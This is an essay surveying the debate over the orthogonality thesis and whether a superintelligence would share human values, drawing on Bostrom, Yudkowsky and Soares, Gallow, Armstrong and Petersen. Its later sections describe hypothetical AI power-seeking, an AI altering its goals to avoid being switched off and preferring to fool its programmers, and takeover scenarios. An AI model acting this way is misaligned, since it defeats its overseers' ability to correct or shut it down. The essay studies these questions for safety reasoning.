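# Whether a superintelligence would share human values, and what follows for the future if it would not

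## The dispute and its terms

A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one, though researchers are trying to. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what such an agent would want. In a well-known statement of the worry, Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, so an extremely intelligent machine might care about nothing that humans care about. Many people accept this but disagree, sometimes sharply, about what it implies for the future of humanity.

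Both sides of the dispute accept that a superintelligence may not want what we want. One side concludes that we should expect disaster. The other argues that if nobody knows what the superintelligence would want, nobody knows which future it would choose, and it might as easily choose a good one.

In steps, the argument from divergence runs like this:

1. A superintelligence may have goals that differ from what humans find desirable.
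2. A superintelligence would be capable enough to steer the future towards whatever its goals favour.
3. So we should expect a disastrous future.

The reply from unknown values has the same starting point:

1. A superintelligence may have goals that differ from what humans find desirable.
2. The bare fact that its goals may differ tells us nothing about which future they favour.
3. Goals we know nothing about are as likely to favour a good future as a disastrous one.
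4. So the possibility of different goals gives us no more reason to expect a disastrous future than a good one.

The argument from divergence does not work as it stands. Its first premise is about what could happen, its conclusion is about what probably will, and no other premise connects the two. We would have to add that the goals a superintelligence ends up with will probably differ from ours, and that most goals that differ from ours are best served by a future that is terrible for us.

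Defenders of the argument usually do add something of the kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that current methods give humans very little ability to pick the future an AI steers towards, and that "most directions aren't good". The second half of that sentence is the missing premise, but it is often left implicit. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, complains that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* claims existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" without ever explicitly formulating a careful argument for it. When Ben Goertzel (2015) tried to write the argument down for its defenders in *Superintelligence*, a review essay on that book, he gave "possible" and "highly probable" as alternative wordings of the middle step, the premise that the AIs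 humans create will be indifferent to humans. He thinks "possible" is defensible and "highly probable" is not.

The reply from unknown values also has a gap, between its second and third steps. Not knowing which future a set of goals favours does not imply that the two kinds of future are equally likely. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates the difference, because its author is as sceptical of confident optimism as of confident pessimism but declines, in the comments, to put the odds at fifty-fifty.

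The second step is also open to doubt. Bostrom lists three ways we might predict a superintelligence's behaviour before meeting it. If its designers can give it a goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If someone makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. And if nearly every goal gives an agent reason to do certain things, such as acquiring resources, we can predict those things without knowing the goal. If any of these methods works, we know more than the reply allows.

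### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that Bostrom introduced in 2003. Its only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It bears humans no malice, but its goal doesn't involve them. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximizer wants steel, factories and electricity only as long as they lead to paperclips. People have instrumental goals too. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do.

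Divergent values are final goals that differ by any amount from what humans find desirable. The term covers the values of the paperclip maximizer, which diverge from ours about as far as values can, and also those of an AI that cares about human health, freedom and happiness just as we do but gives no weight to privacy.

A catastrophic future is one in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its fate. If the paperclip maximizer turns the planet into paperclips and the people with it, that is a catastrophic future. So is one in which an AI keeps humans fed and comfortable in a reserve, for ever, with no say in anything that matters. A benign future is one in which humanity survives, keeps a say in its fate and fares acceptably. Imagine an AI that wants to know the digits of pi, makes do with a few buildings full of computers, and leaves people to run their own affairs. (Whether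 an AI with that goal *would* make do with a few buildings is itself in dispute. Bostrom thinks it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might get in the way.)

These two categories don't cover every possibility, since humanity could keep control of its fate and still create a miserable future. Some writers also use a wider standard, under which a future could count as a disaster even if every human were still alive. The case for alarm, as set out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, includes the claim that the outcomes such systems want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe" by human standards.

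### Two readings of "favours no future"

Someone who gives the reply from unknown values may use the slogan "values we know nothing about favour no future", which can mean two things.

It can be a claim about our expectations, that learning an AI's values may diverge from ours should not raise our probability of catastrophe. Or it can be a claim about the AI's preferences, that an agent with unknown values is as likely to prefer one outcome as another. You can hold the first claim without any view of how the AI's preferences are distributed, simply because you think the evidence is too weak to change your estimate.

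Gallow proves a precise version of the claim about preferences. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A function *D* assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds Sia likes more. Since we don't know *D*, we treat it as a random draw that meets three conditions. First, we expect Sia to like every world equally. Second, for each world, we think she is as likely to like it more than expected by any given amount as to like it less by that amount. Third, learning how much she likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

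Now give Sia two acts, A and B, whose likely consequences differ. She prefers A when its expected utility is higher, which is to say when this sum, taken over all worlds *W*, is greater than zero:

Σ *D*(*W*) × [*P*_A(*W*) − *P*_B(*W*)]

Here *P*_A(*W*) is the probability Sia gives to world *W* if she does A, and *P*_B(*W*) is the probability if she does B. Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so the differences in the square brackets add up to zero, and the average level of *D* cancels out. The remaining terms are independent and each is symmetric around its own average, so their sum is symmetric around zero. The sum is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, which means Sia is just as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever A and B are.

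This might support the claim about our expectations as follows. Suppose one act leads to a benign future and another to a catastrophic one. Sia is equally likely to prefer either act, and she is powerful enough to get what she prefers. So we should regard the two futures as equally likely, and not knowing her values gives us no reason to think catastrophe is more likely.

The inference holds when there are exactly two options, but Gallow points out that it may fail when there are more, because an option can have an even chance of being preferred to each rival and a smaller chance of being preferred to all of them. Suppose Sia can bring about any one of ten futures with certainty, her liking for each comes from the same distribution, and humanity does well in only one. That future has an even chance of beating any particular rival, but only a one in ten chance of being her favorite. If humanity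 did well in nine of the ten, there would be a nine in ten chance that her favorite was one of those. So to get from odds about the AI's preferences to odds about the future, we also need to know how many futures of each kind there are and what should count as one future, and the model doesn't include either.

Another question is whether an AI's values should be treated as a random draw at all. Gallow accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for some task might well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Goertzel says flatly that a mind humans engineer and teach isn't random, and neither are its descendants.

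The claim that divergence shouldn't raise our probability of catastrophe is safe only for people who weren't relying on shared values to begin with. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% because she has always assumed that a very intelligent machine would share her values. She then becomes convinced that its values are completely unknown, and she treats the outcome as a coin toss. Unknown values "favour no future" in her new view, yet learning that they are unknown has raised her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 50%.

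For the same reason, showing that the odds are even would not help an optimist much. Yudkowsky and Soares note that "maybe it's fifty-fifty" would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. They don't accept those odds, though, and they explain why with a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple. Anyone can make up as many stories in which this comes true as stories in which it doesn't, but the prediction is still bad because it picks out a very narrow outcome that won't happen unless some powerful force is aiming at it. They think a good future with a superintelligence is narrow in the same way. The two sides ought to be arguing about that claim, which concerns how goals relate to outcomes.

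### Possible, likely, catastrophic

"Its values may diverge" can mean any of three things, which people often confuse and which each need their own evidence. The first is that a superintelligence could have final goals that differ from what humans find desirable. The second is that the superintelligence people actually build will probably have such goals. The third is that a superintelligence with such goals would bring about a catastrophic future.

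Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that a superintelligence could lack human values. His paper includes the words "in principle", and a footnote explains that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Goertzel finds it odd to dwell on such a claim, since the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that. The comparison is a little unfair, because we have excellent reasons to think the chicken extremely improbable and no comparable reasons to think the same of a superintelligence without human values.

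People often move from saying that a superintelligence's values might differ from ours to saying that they probably will, without defending the step. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises Bostrom's story as including the premise that there is "no special reason" to think a superintelligence will share our goals and values. That premise alone doesn't show that it probably *won't* share them, since having no special reason to expect shared values isn't a reason to expect different ones. Reaching that conclusion requires a view of how the AI gets its values. Goertzel, in a 2010 essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports what he took to be a main ingredient of people's thinking, that a mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans. That would make divergence likely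 if building an AI were anything like picking a mind at random.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) addresses the claim that divergence is catastrophic with an example of how a seemingly modest difference in values can lead to a bad outcome. In a restaurant, the number of meals prepared trades off against customer satisfaction, and an AI's value function increases with both. This seems close to what the owner wants, but the feasible combination that scores highest can be one where the kitchen only maximizes meals and customer satisfaction is zero. The paper derives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes are possible for a wide class of environments and alignment tests. It doesn't give their probability, because that would require a prior distribution over the value functions an AI might end up with, which the model doesn't include.

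Likelihood and severity need separate estimates because people can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about both. If you think there's a 90% chance that an AI's values will diverge and a 10% chance that diverging values end in catastrophe, multiplying the two gives a 9% chance of catastrophe by that route. Someone who puts the chances at 10% and 90% gets the same 9%, but would want different research done.

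The argument also depends on how broadly we define divergence. If values diverge whenever they differ from ours by any amount, then divergence is close to certain, since even two humans who know each other well don't want exactly the same things. The dispute is then almost entirely about whether a difference of the size we should expect would be catastrophic. If we reserve the word for differences as large as those between us and a paperclip maximizer, catastrophe follows much more easily, and the hard part is showing that such large differences are likely. It is a mistake to use the broad sense to show that divergence is nearly certain and then the narrow sense to show that it would be fatal.

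Goertzel makes a related criticism, that in most of the book Bostrom fails to separate the claim that danger to humans is possible from the claim that doom is the default. His example is the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", which he reads as showing only that doom can't be ruled out. This has some merit as a complaint about Bostrom's emphasis, but it has less force against Yudkowsky, who according to Gallow regularly asserts outright that everyone's death is the most likely result. Goertzel concludes that uncertainty about these outcomes doesn't justify giving them a high probability, but, by the same reasoning, it doesn't justify giving them a low one either.

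### The main views

Five views dominate the debate, and they differ mainly on where an AI's values come from and how large a gap between AI and human values would cause a catastrophe.

- Bostrom and others hold that intelligence does not bring human values with it, however much of it an agent has.
- Others expect a superintelligence to come to value what humans value or at least to behave ethically, as the title of Petersen's paper suggests, or else deny, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) does, that intelligence and values are separable at all.
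- A third group holds that values we know nothing about favour no future, often by way of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no evidence distinguishes them.
- Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the values an AI could have lead to catastrophe, because a future that is good for humans is such a small target.
- On the remaining view, which goes by the name of instrumental convergence, the details of an AI's values hardly matter, because almost any final goal would give it reason to seek power. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, applies this to an AI that cares about as many as ten million strange things, none of them best served by people being "happy and alive and free".

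Power-seeking alone doesn't lead to catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists two further premises the argument for catastrophe needs: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that a superhuman AI that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks to humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes an earlier step, and contends that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a strong enough form.

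## The case that intelligence does not bring human values

People who imagine a non-human intelligence tend to give it human wants without noticing. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history has no reason to find human women attractive, and the artist probably never asked whether it would. Bostrom thinks a machine could be stranger than any alien. An alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, avoiding injury or its offspring. An AI needn't care about any of these, and its one final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

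### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence level and final goal.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Under his definition, someone who devoted his life to counting sand would be intelligent if he was good at working out how to do it, though most of us would hesitate to call him that.

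Nick Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Bostrom treats morality similarly. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. People who expect intelligent minds to converge on morality doubt that the ability to plan can be separated so neatly from the ability to grasp moral facts.

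Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky set out many of his views on AI, has a good answer to the objection that the argument succeeds only because it defines intelligence narrowly. If a machine can surround a star with solar collectors, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it any less powerful.

Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any combination of intelligence and final goals is possible, which allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes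 five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. These exclusions weaken the thesis very little, since neither rules out a goal such as making paperclips.

### Belief and motivation

David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that there is milk in the fridge won't get you out of your chair unless you want some milk. If he was right, an AI could learn every fact there is, including any facts about morality, and keep the same final goals. That would answer the natural objection to the thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what is good and therefore want it.

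Hume's view is contested, so Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs about the good motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, as when a smoker lights another cigarette while sincerely believing he ought to stop. An agent might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Or its makers might build something with nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, just a process that searches for actions leading to a given outcome and carries them out. Hume and his critics were arguing about creatures like us, and neither side's theory clearly applies to such a process.

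Bostrom says only that each of these possibilities would be enough, without showing that any is real. That is a respectable position for a claim about what is possible in principle, because an opponent has to rule out all of them. The opponent can still object that an agent with an overriding desire for something pointless would have to be damaged somehow, and that the damage would limit how intelligent it could become.

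### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky's best-known picture is meant to make that thought less convincing. It is a map of every mind that could exist. All the humans who have ever lived fit in a tiny dot, because we share one brain design, and artificial intelligence could be almost anywhere else. (The phrase "space of possible minds" goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, which Yampolskiy (2014) takes as his starting point in *The Universe of Minds*.) Bostrom makes the same point with Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a slapstick comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but anyone who compared their brains would find them very similar.

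Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. The claim that every possible mind cares about X then has that many chances to be false, because a single mind that doesn't care about X would disprove it.

This argument is weaker than the number makes it look. If something about intelligence rules out a goal, it rules it out in every intelligent design, however many there are. A sceptical reader commenting on Arbital's main article makes a comparison with whole numbers: there are infinitely many, and none has two different prime factorisations. The article concedes that someone who finds paperclip-lovers absurd could say that the size of the space equally supports the existence of brilliant minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky replied to the sceptic that the picture was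 only meant to stop people asking "What does this strange new species want?" and that other arguments complete the case.

### Paperclips for pay

The best of those other arguments starts from a human being with an ordinary motive. In steps, Arbital has it like this:

1. Suppose aliens offered you a million dollars for every paperclip you made. You would have no special difficulty in estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or in looking for a plan that produces a lot of them.
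2. So a mind can work out which actions lead to the most paperclips, and the answer doesn't depend on why it is asking.
3. Another mind could have the same machinery for finding the answer, connected straight to its actions, so that it does whatever leads to the most paperclips without being paid.
4. That mind has paperclips as its final goal, and it is as good at planning as you would be if you were working for the money.

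*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's short version of this argument, in which a system that can work out which actions lead to paperclips becomes a paperclip-seeking agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output". In *Orthogonality*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares use the example of tiny titanium cubes. They argue that a man who has to sell cubes to feed his family doesn't stop because cubes are boring, and neither would a machine whose actions simply follow its calculations about cubes. They add that such a machine could do very well on a written ethics exam and know which action was the most moral, without that knowledge affecting what it did.

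Arbital distinguishes a weak conclusion from a strong one. The weak one is that for any goal you could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it for its own sake. The strong one is that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and the only difficulty it faces in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong version answers the worry that an agent with a strange goal must have a damaged mind. If wanting paperclips required a blind spot, an agent paid to make paperclips would be smarter than one that wanted them for their own sake, and it is hard to say what the blind spot would be.

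One argument that a superintelligence would share human values is that it would need curiosity. An agent that cares only about paperclips might never study electromagnetism, and would lose out to agents that find physics interesting. But a competent paperclip maximizer will study physics if that leads to more paperclips. Another argument is that the agent would think hard about its goal and drop it. Arbital responds by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximizer refuses to start valuing human welfare, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

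In the comments Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people are too confident in the strong version, which Yudkowsky had given a 99% probability. Christiano sees several reasons an agent with an arbitrary goal might be noticeably less efficient than a rival with the same resources. Systems that simply want to expand their own influence could have an edge, because they needn't spend effort keeping their internal processes aligned with some further purpose. Complicated goals might also be harder to pursue than simple ones. He doesn't think the disadvantage need be large. In a toy model where two projects race and luck matters a good deal, a project that is 5% less productive still has about a 48% chance of winning.

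His objection offers no comfort to anyone who hopes the thesis is false. If it is false, he expects "human values", far more than paperclips, to be hard to combine with great intelligence.

### From ideal agents to real ones

These arguments concern agents that could exist in some abstract sense. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to extend them to agents that could exist in our universe, and then to agents we could build.

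Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Rewarding AIXI for achieving any measurable goal would produce an extremely capable agent with that goal. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines asking a similar super-agent, with unlimited resources, to design a machine that could run in our universe and would achieve the goal as well as possible. He says this machine would be the intelligent real-world agent we were looking for. Anyone who denies this has to hold that a highly motivated society, given a million years and huge resources, would fail to design an efficient machine with that goal.

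The argument is less conclusive than it sounds. If efficient machines with a certain goal were impossible, the super-agent's best design would still be a poor one. And a machine can serve a goal without having that goal itself, as cows do when they provide a farmer with milk. Armstrong more or less admits the first problem when he says that the million-year society only illustrates how strong a claim his opponent is making. He has shifted the burden of proof to his opponent, which I think is fair, since the opponent ought to be able to explain what would go wrong.

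His argument about AIs that humans could build starts from the variety of human motives, which runs from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He argues that if we can build human-level AIs, we can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, and then extend the range to other goals. One of his methods is modelled on a man with a gun to his head, who will work hard for whatever the gunman wants. A simple program that checks progress towards a goal could take the role of the gunman, and the rest of the AI could take the role of the victim.

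Armstrong's argument for superhuman AIs relies on an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask an oracle what each possible action would lead to, the two together would amount to a superintelligence that wants paperclips. This is the argument from paid paperclips again, except that one system does the calculations and another has the goal. If no such combination can work, then either nobody can build an oracle or its answers somehow become useless to anyone with the wrong goal. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, not to have proved it.

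### Possible, uncorrelated, improbable

The arguments so far are about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. They don't show that the two are uncorrelated, and even a lack of correlation wouldn't show that human-friendly goals are improbable.

A house of any size can be painted any colour, but size and colour could still be correlated, because the owners of large houses might mostly prefer white. Even if the two were uncorrelated, white houses could be common. If nine in ten houses of every size were white, knowing a house's size wouldn't help you guess its colour, but white would still be the best guess.

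For AIs, a lack of correlation would mean that

*P*(friendly | very intelligent) = *P*(friendly)

where "friendly" means having human-friendly goals. This leaves the value of *P*(friendly) completely open. It could be 0.9 or one in a billion. The orthogonality thesis is weaker than the equation, since all it requires is that intelligent friendly agents and intelligent unfriendly ones are both possible.

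The name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easy to misread the thesis as a claim that intelligence and values are uncorrelated, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" in that sense. Bostrom's image of two axes encourages the same reading. So does Armstrong's opening list of scientists, whose ethics ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to the crimes of Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. A few chosen cases can show that great intelligence and great cruelty sometimes go together, but you would need something like a survey to find out whether they are correlated.

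In one sentence, Bostrom goes beyond claiming that a superintelligence could lack human values and writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. This would matter a lot if true, but it is a claim about how people build AIs, and his arguments for the orthogonality thesis don't support it.

The same distinction helps answer the objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Classical decision theory describes an agent with one set of variables for what it knows and another for what it wants, so it assumes from the start that the two are independent. The objection is that in evolved creatures they depend on each other, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be right about animals, and it is some reason to expect a correlation between intelligence and values. To refute the thesis,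 though, the objection would have to show that nobody could build an intelligent system any other way.

### When an AI has reason to change its goals

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two readings of Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary". Weak orthogonality holds that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with *some* environment, while strong orthogonality holds that nearly any pairing is compatible with *any* environment. They accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

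The main example is an AI that wants only paperclips and has reached human-level intelligence. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and it makes the change easy for them to verify.

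A paperclip maximizer could have good reason to split its goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a 90% chance of surviving to make half a million if it splits its goal. Keeping the goal yields 100,000 paperclips on average, and splitting it yields 450,000. By its original standard, the AI does better if it stops caring only about paperclips. Similarly, Gandhi would have to reconsider refusing the pill if taking it saved more lives than he would go on to take.

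Bostrom had already listed this kind of case among the exceptions to his claim that agents will protect their final goals. Miller and colleagues add that a smarter AI will understand such bargains better, so its goals will depend on its intelligence. How much its goals change also depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. An AI much more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to reassure anyone, so it keeps its goals. One that deals with a few other powerful agents will probably make some changes. If many equally matched AIs compete and can barely survive, they may all end up with nearly the same goals, the ones best suited to influencing their rivals.

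This objection doesn't affect Armstrong's version, because he claims only that agents with each goal can exist and says explicitly that he isn't describing how goals change over time. Strong orthogonality looks false as a prediction that a superintelligence will keep whatever goals it started with. But these changes don't generally lead to human values. The AI in the example accommodates its programmers because they can switch it off and check what it wants, and it would rather fool them if it could. In the competitive case, the goals that win out are those that help an AI survive among other AIs, and they may have nothing to do with humans.

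### What the thesis leaves open

Armstrong says the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence isn't enough to guarantee good goals, so they will have to work at putting good goals in. Arbital draws both a hopeful and a grim conclusion. If nearly any goal can go with great intelligence, then it is possible to build a kind superintelligence, but also possible to try, fail, and find that the result doesn't become kind by itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't ensure that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

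These arguments don't establish how likely a superintelligence is to have any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, make much the same reservation as Bostrom about how easy a given goal would be to instil, and base their pessimism on a separate argument about training. So the thesis should worry someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind *because* it is intelligent, but someone who expects its makers to train it to be kind can accept every argument for orthogonality without changing her mind.

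## The case that a superintelligence would come to value what humans value

Some people disagree with Bostrom and think that a mind that kept getting smarter would come to want what is worth wanting. The simplest argument for this relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If it is a fact that torturing people for fun is wrong, just as it is a fact that 7 is prime, then a mind better than us at discovering facts should discover that moral fact too.

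### Discovering what is worth wanting

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The blogger thinks that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. In the same way, the blogger argues, a machine vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing, and would pursue it instead.

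The argument requires that moral facts exist, that intelligence is enough to discover them, and that discovering them changes what the machine does. On discovery, Bentham's Bulldog points out that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors, and nobody learns these things by observation. If a mind can learn about numbers by reasoning, he sees no reason why it couldn't learn about good and bad the same way. He also draws on human history, since we evolved to reproduce but reasoned our way past some of the instincts that came with that. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't show that we are likely to build one, because it's just as easy to imagine a brilliant mind that rejects evolution but is right about everything else, and nobody expects to build that.

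That is a good answer to anyone who relies on imagination alone. But the creationist machine would keep making wrong predictions about fossils and drug-resistant bacteria, which would give it a reason to reconsider. A paperclip maximizer needn't get any prediction wrong, so it lacks the usual reason to reconsider. Mathematics is a better comparison, because mathematicians don't rely on predictions either, though they can often show that a false claim leads to a contradiction.

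The philosopher Richard Chappell, who doesn't dispute realism, pressed this point in the comments. He separates procedural rationality (weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence) from substantive rationality (responding correctly to what is really worth caring about), and thinks intelligence is roughly the procedural kind and wisdom the substantive kind. He pictures all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many centres, each a perfectly coherent set of views. Reasoning pulls you towards a centre, but nothing marks the true one, so a mind that starts from an arbitrary place will probably never reach it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can let you grasp new truths as well as make your existing beliefs more coherent.

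Another commenter objected that the argument is circular. As Bostrom said, Parfit's man could be a superb planner, so even if we call him irrational, we can't assume that more intelligence would make him rational. This objection seems right, and it leaves the argument almost entirely dependent on the comparison with mathematics.

Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not act on it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that sincerely judging an action wrong is necessarily linked to having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. The realist argument seems to need internalism, but a minimal motivation isn't enough, since stronger desires can override it, as they do in Bostrom's example of the smoker. An internalist could also say that a machine that answers every ethical question correctly, but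 has no motivation to act on the answers, hasn't made any sincere moral judgments. Internalism would then give no reason to expect the machine to act morally. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise holds that the argument from realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis about 50% likely, and he gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity. If his doubts about orthogonality all come from the realist argument, he must think the rest of that argument has about a 59% chance of holding if realism is true (50 divided by 85). Chappell would presumably put that last figure much lower.

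He also tries to raise the 85% with a wager. If realism is false, he argues, then nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. One reply to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* on the Alignment Forum objects that this misunderstands realism, which is only a view about whether moral claims state facts. Even if the wager gives us a reason to act as though realism were true, it can't make an AI any more likely to discover moral facts.

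Some historical evidence also supports this view. Dung, who goes on to reject the view, cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the best-known exception. Intelligence may help people see through vicious doctrines. But those scientists grew up among other people and already had ordinary human feelings, so we can't infer from their example what intelligence would do for a mind without such feelings.

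### Learning a complicated goal

Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that there are moral facts to discover. He first points out that "maximize paperclips" isn't a simple goal. The machine would have to settle whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts when it couldn't hold anything we'd call paper, and whether a working clip counts after the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip has to be useful to count, the paperclip maximizer is much less frightening.

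Bostrom agrees that the machine would have to learn its final goal, since nobody could write down all the answers in advance. But it's hard to see how it could, because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine has a standard by which its paperclip goal falls short, that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no such standard, any change of goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and he answers that people often start with a vague aim and fill it in. Scrooge may always have wanted to be happy, but he had to learn what his happiness would consist of, and he did so by judging how well his beliefs, plans and aims fitted together. Petersen thinks this kind of coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

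Coherence alone won't make anyone good. Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim was to maximise suffering. So he adds some facts about what sort of thing an AI is:

1. A coherent agent has to get along with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who shares the indifference of Parfit's man and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. She looks less like one agent with an odd taste than like two agents at war.
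2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What connects them is that they pursue the same goal.
3. The connection runs backwards too. The AI's designers aimed it at something, so to work out what its own goal is, it has to work out what they wanted. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
4. Similar connections run from the designers to everyone else. The AI ends up looking for coherence among all creatures' goals, and Petersen thinks that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

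Step 3 is Petersen's own addition to premises he draws from Bostrom, and it is the hardest to believe. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery can know exactly what they intended and become a dentist without misunderstanding her own goals.

Petersen's argument also requires the AI to treat its goal as an open question. But a goal that is too complicated for a programmer to write down may still be settled for the machine that has it. Training might produce an AI that accepts or rejects each 20-nanometre clip without considering what anyone meant by "paperclip". Some designs would make the AI treat its goal as an open question, including one that Bostrom favours, in which it keeps updating its estimate of which goal is right. The designers would then have to tell it what makes a goal right, and Petersen admits that how to do this is a mystery.

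He also concedes that a simple goal might not need to be learned. He says we would still be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and tolerances, and build a superintelligence that wanted as many of those as possible.

### Two kinds of intelligence

The argument for AI risk may also depend on using the word "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it with two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think each premise is true in a different sense of the word. An AI would need *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, to escape our control. *Instrumental* intelligence, the planning skill that Bostrom means by the word, can go with any goal. The conclusion doesn't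 follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon argue that using either sense throughout makes one of the premises false.

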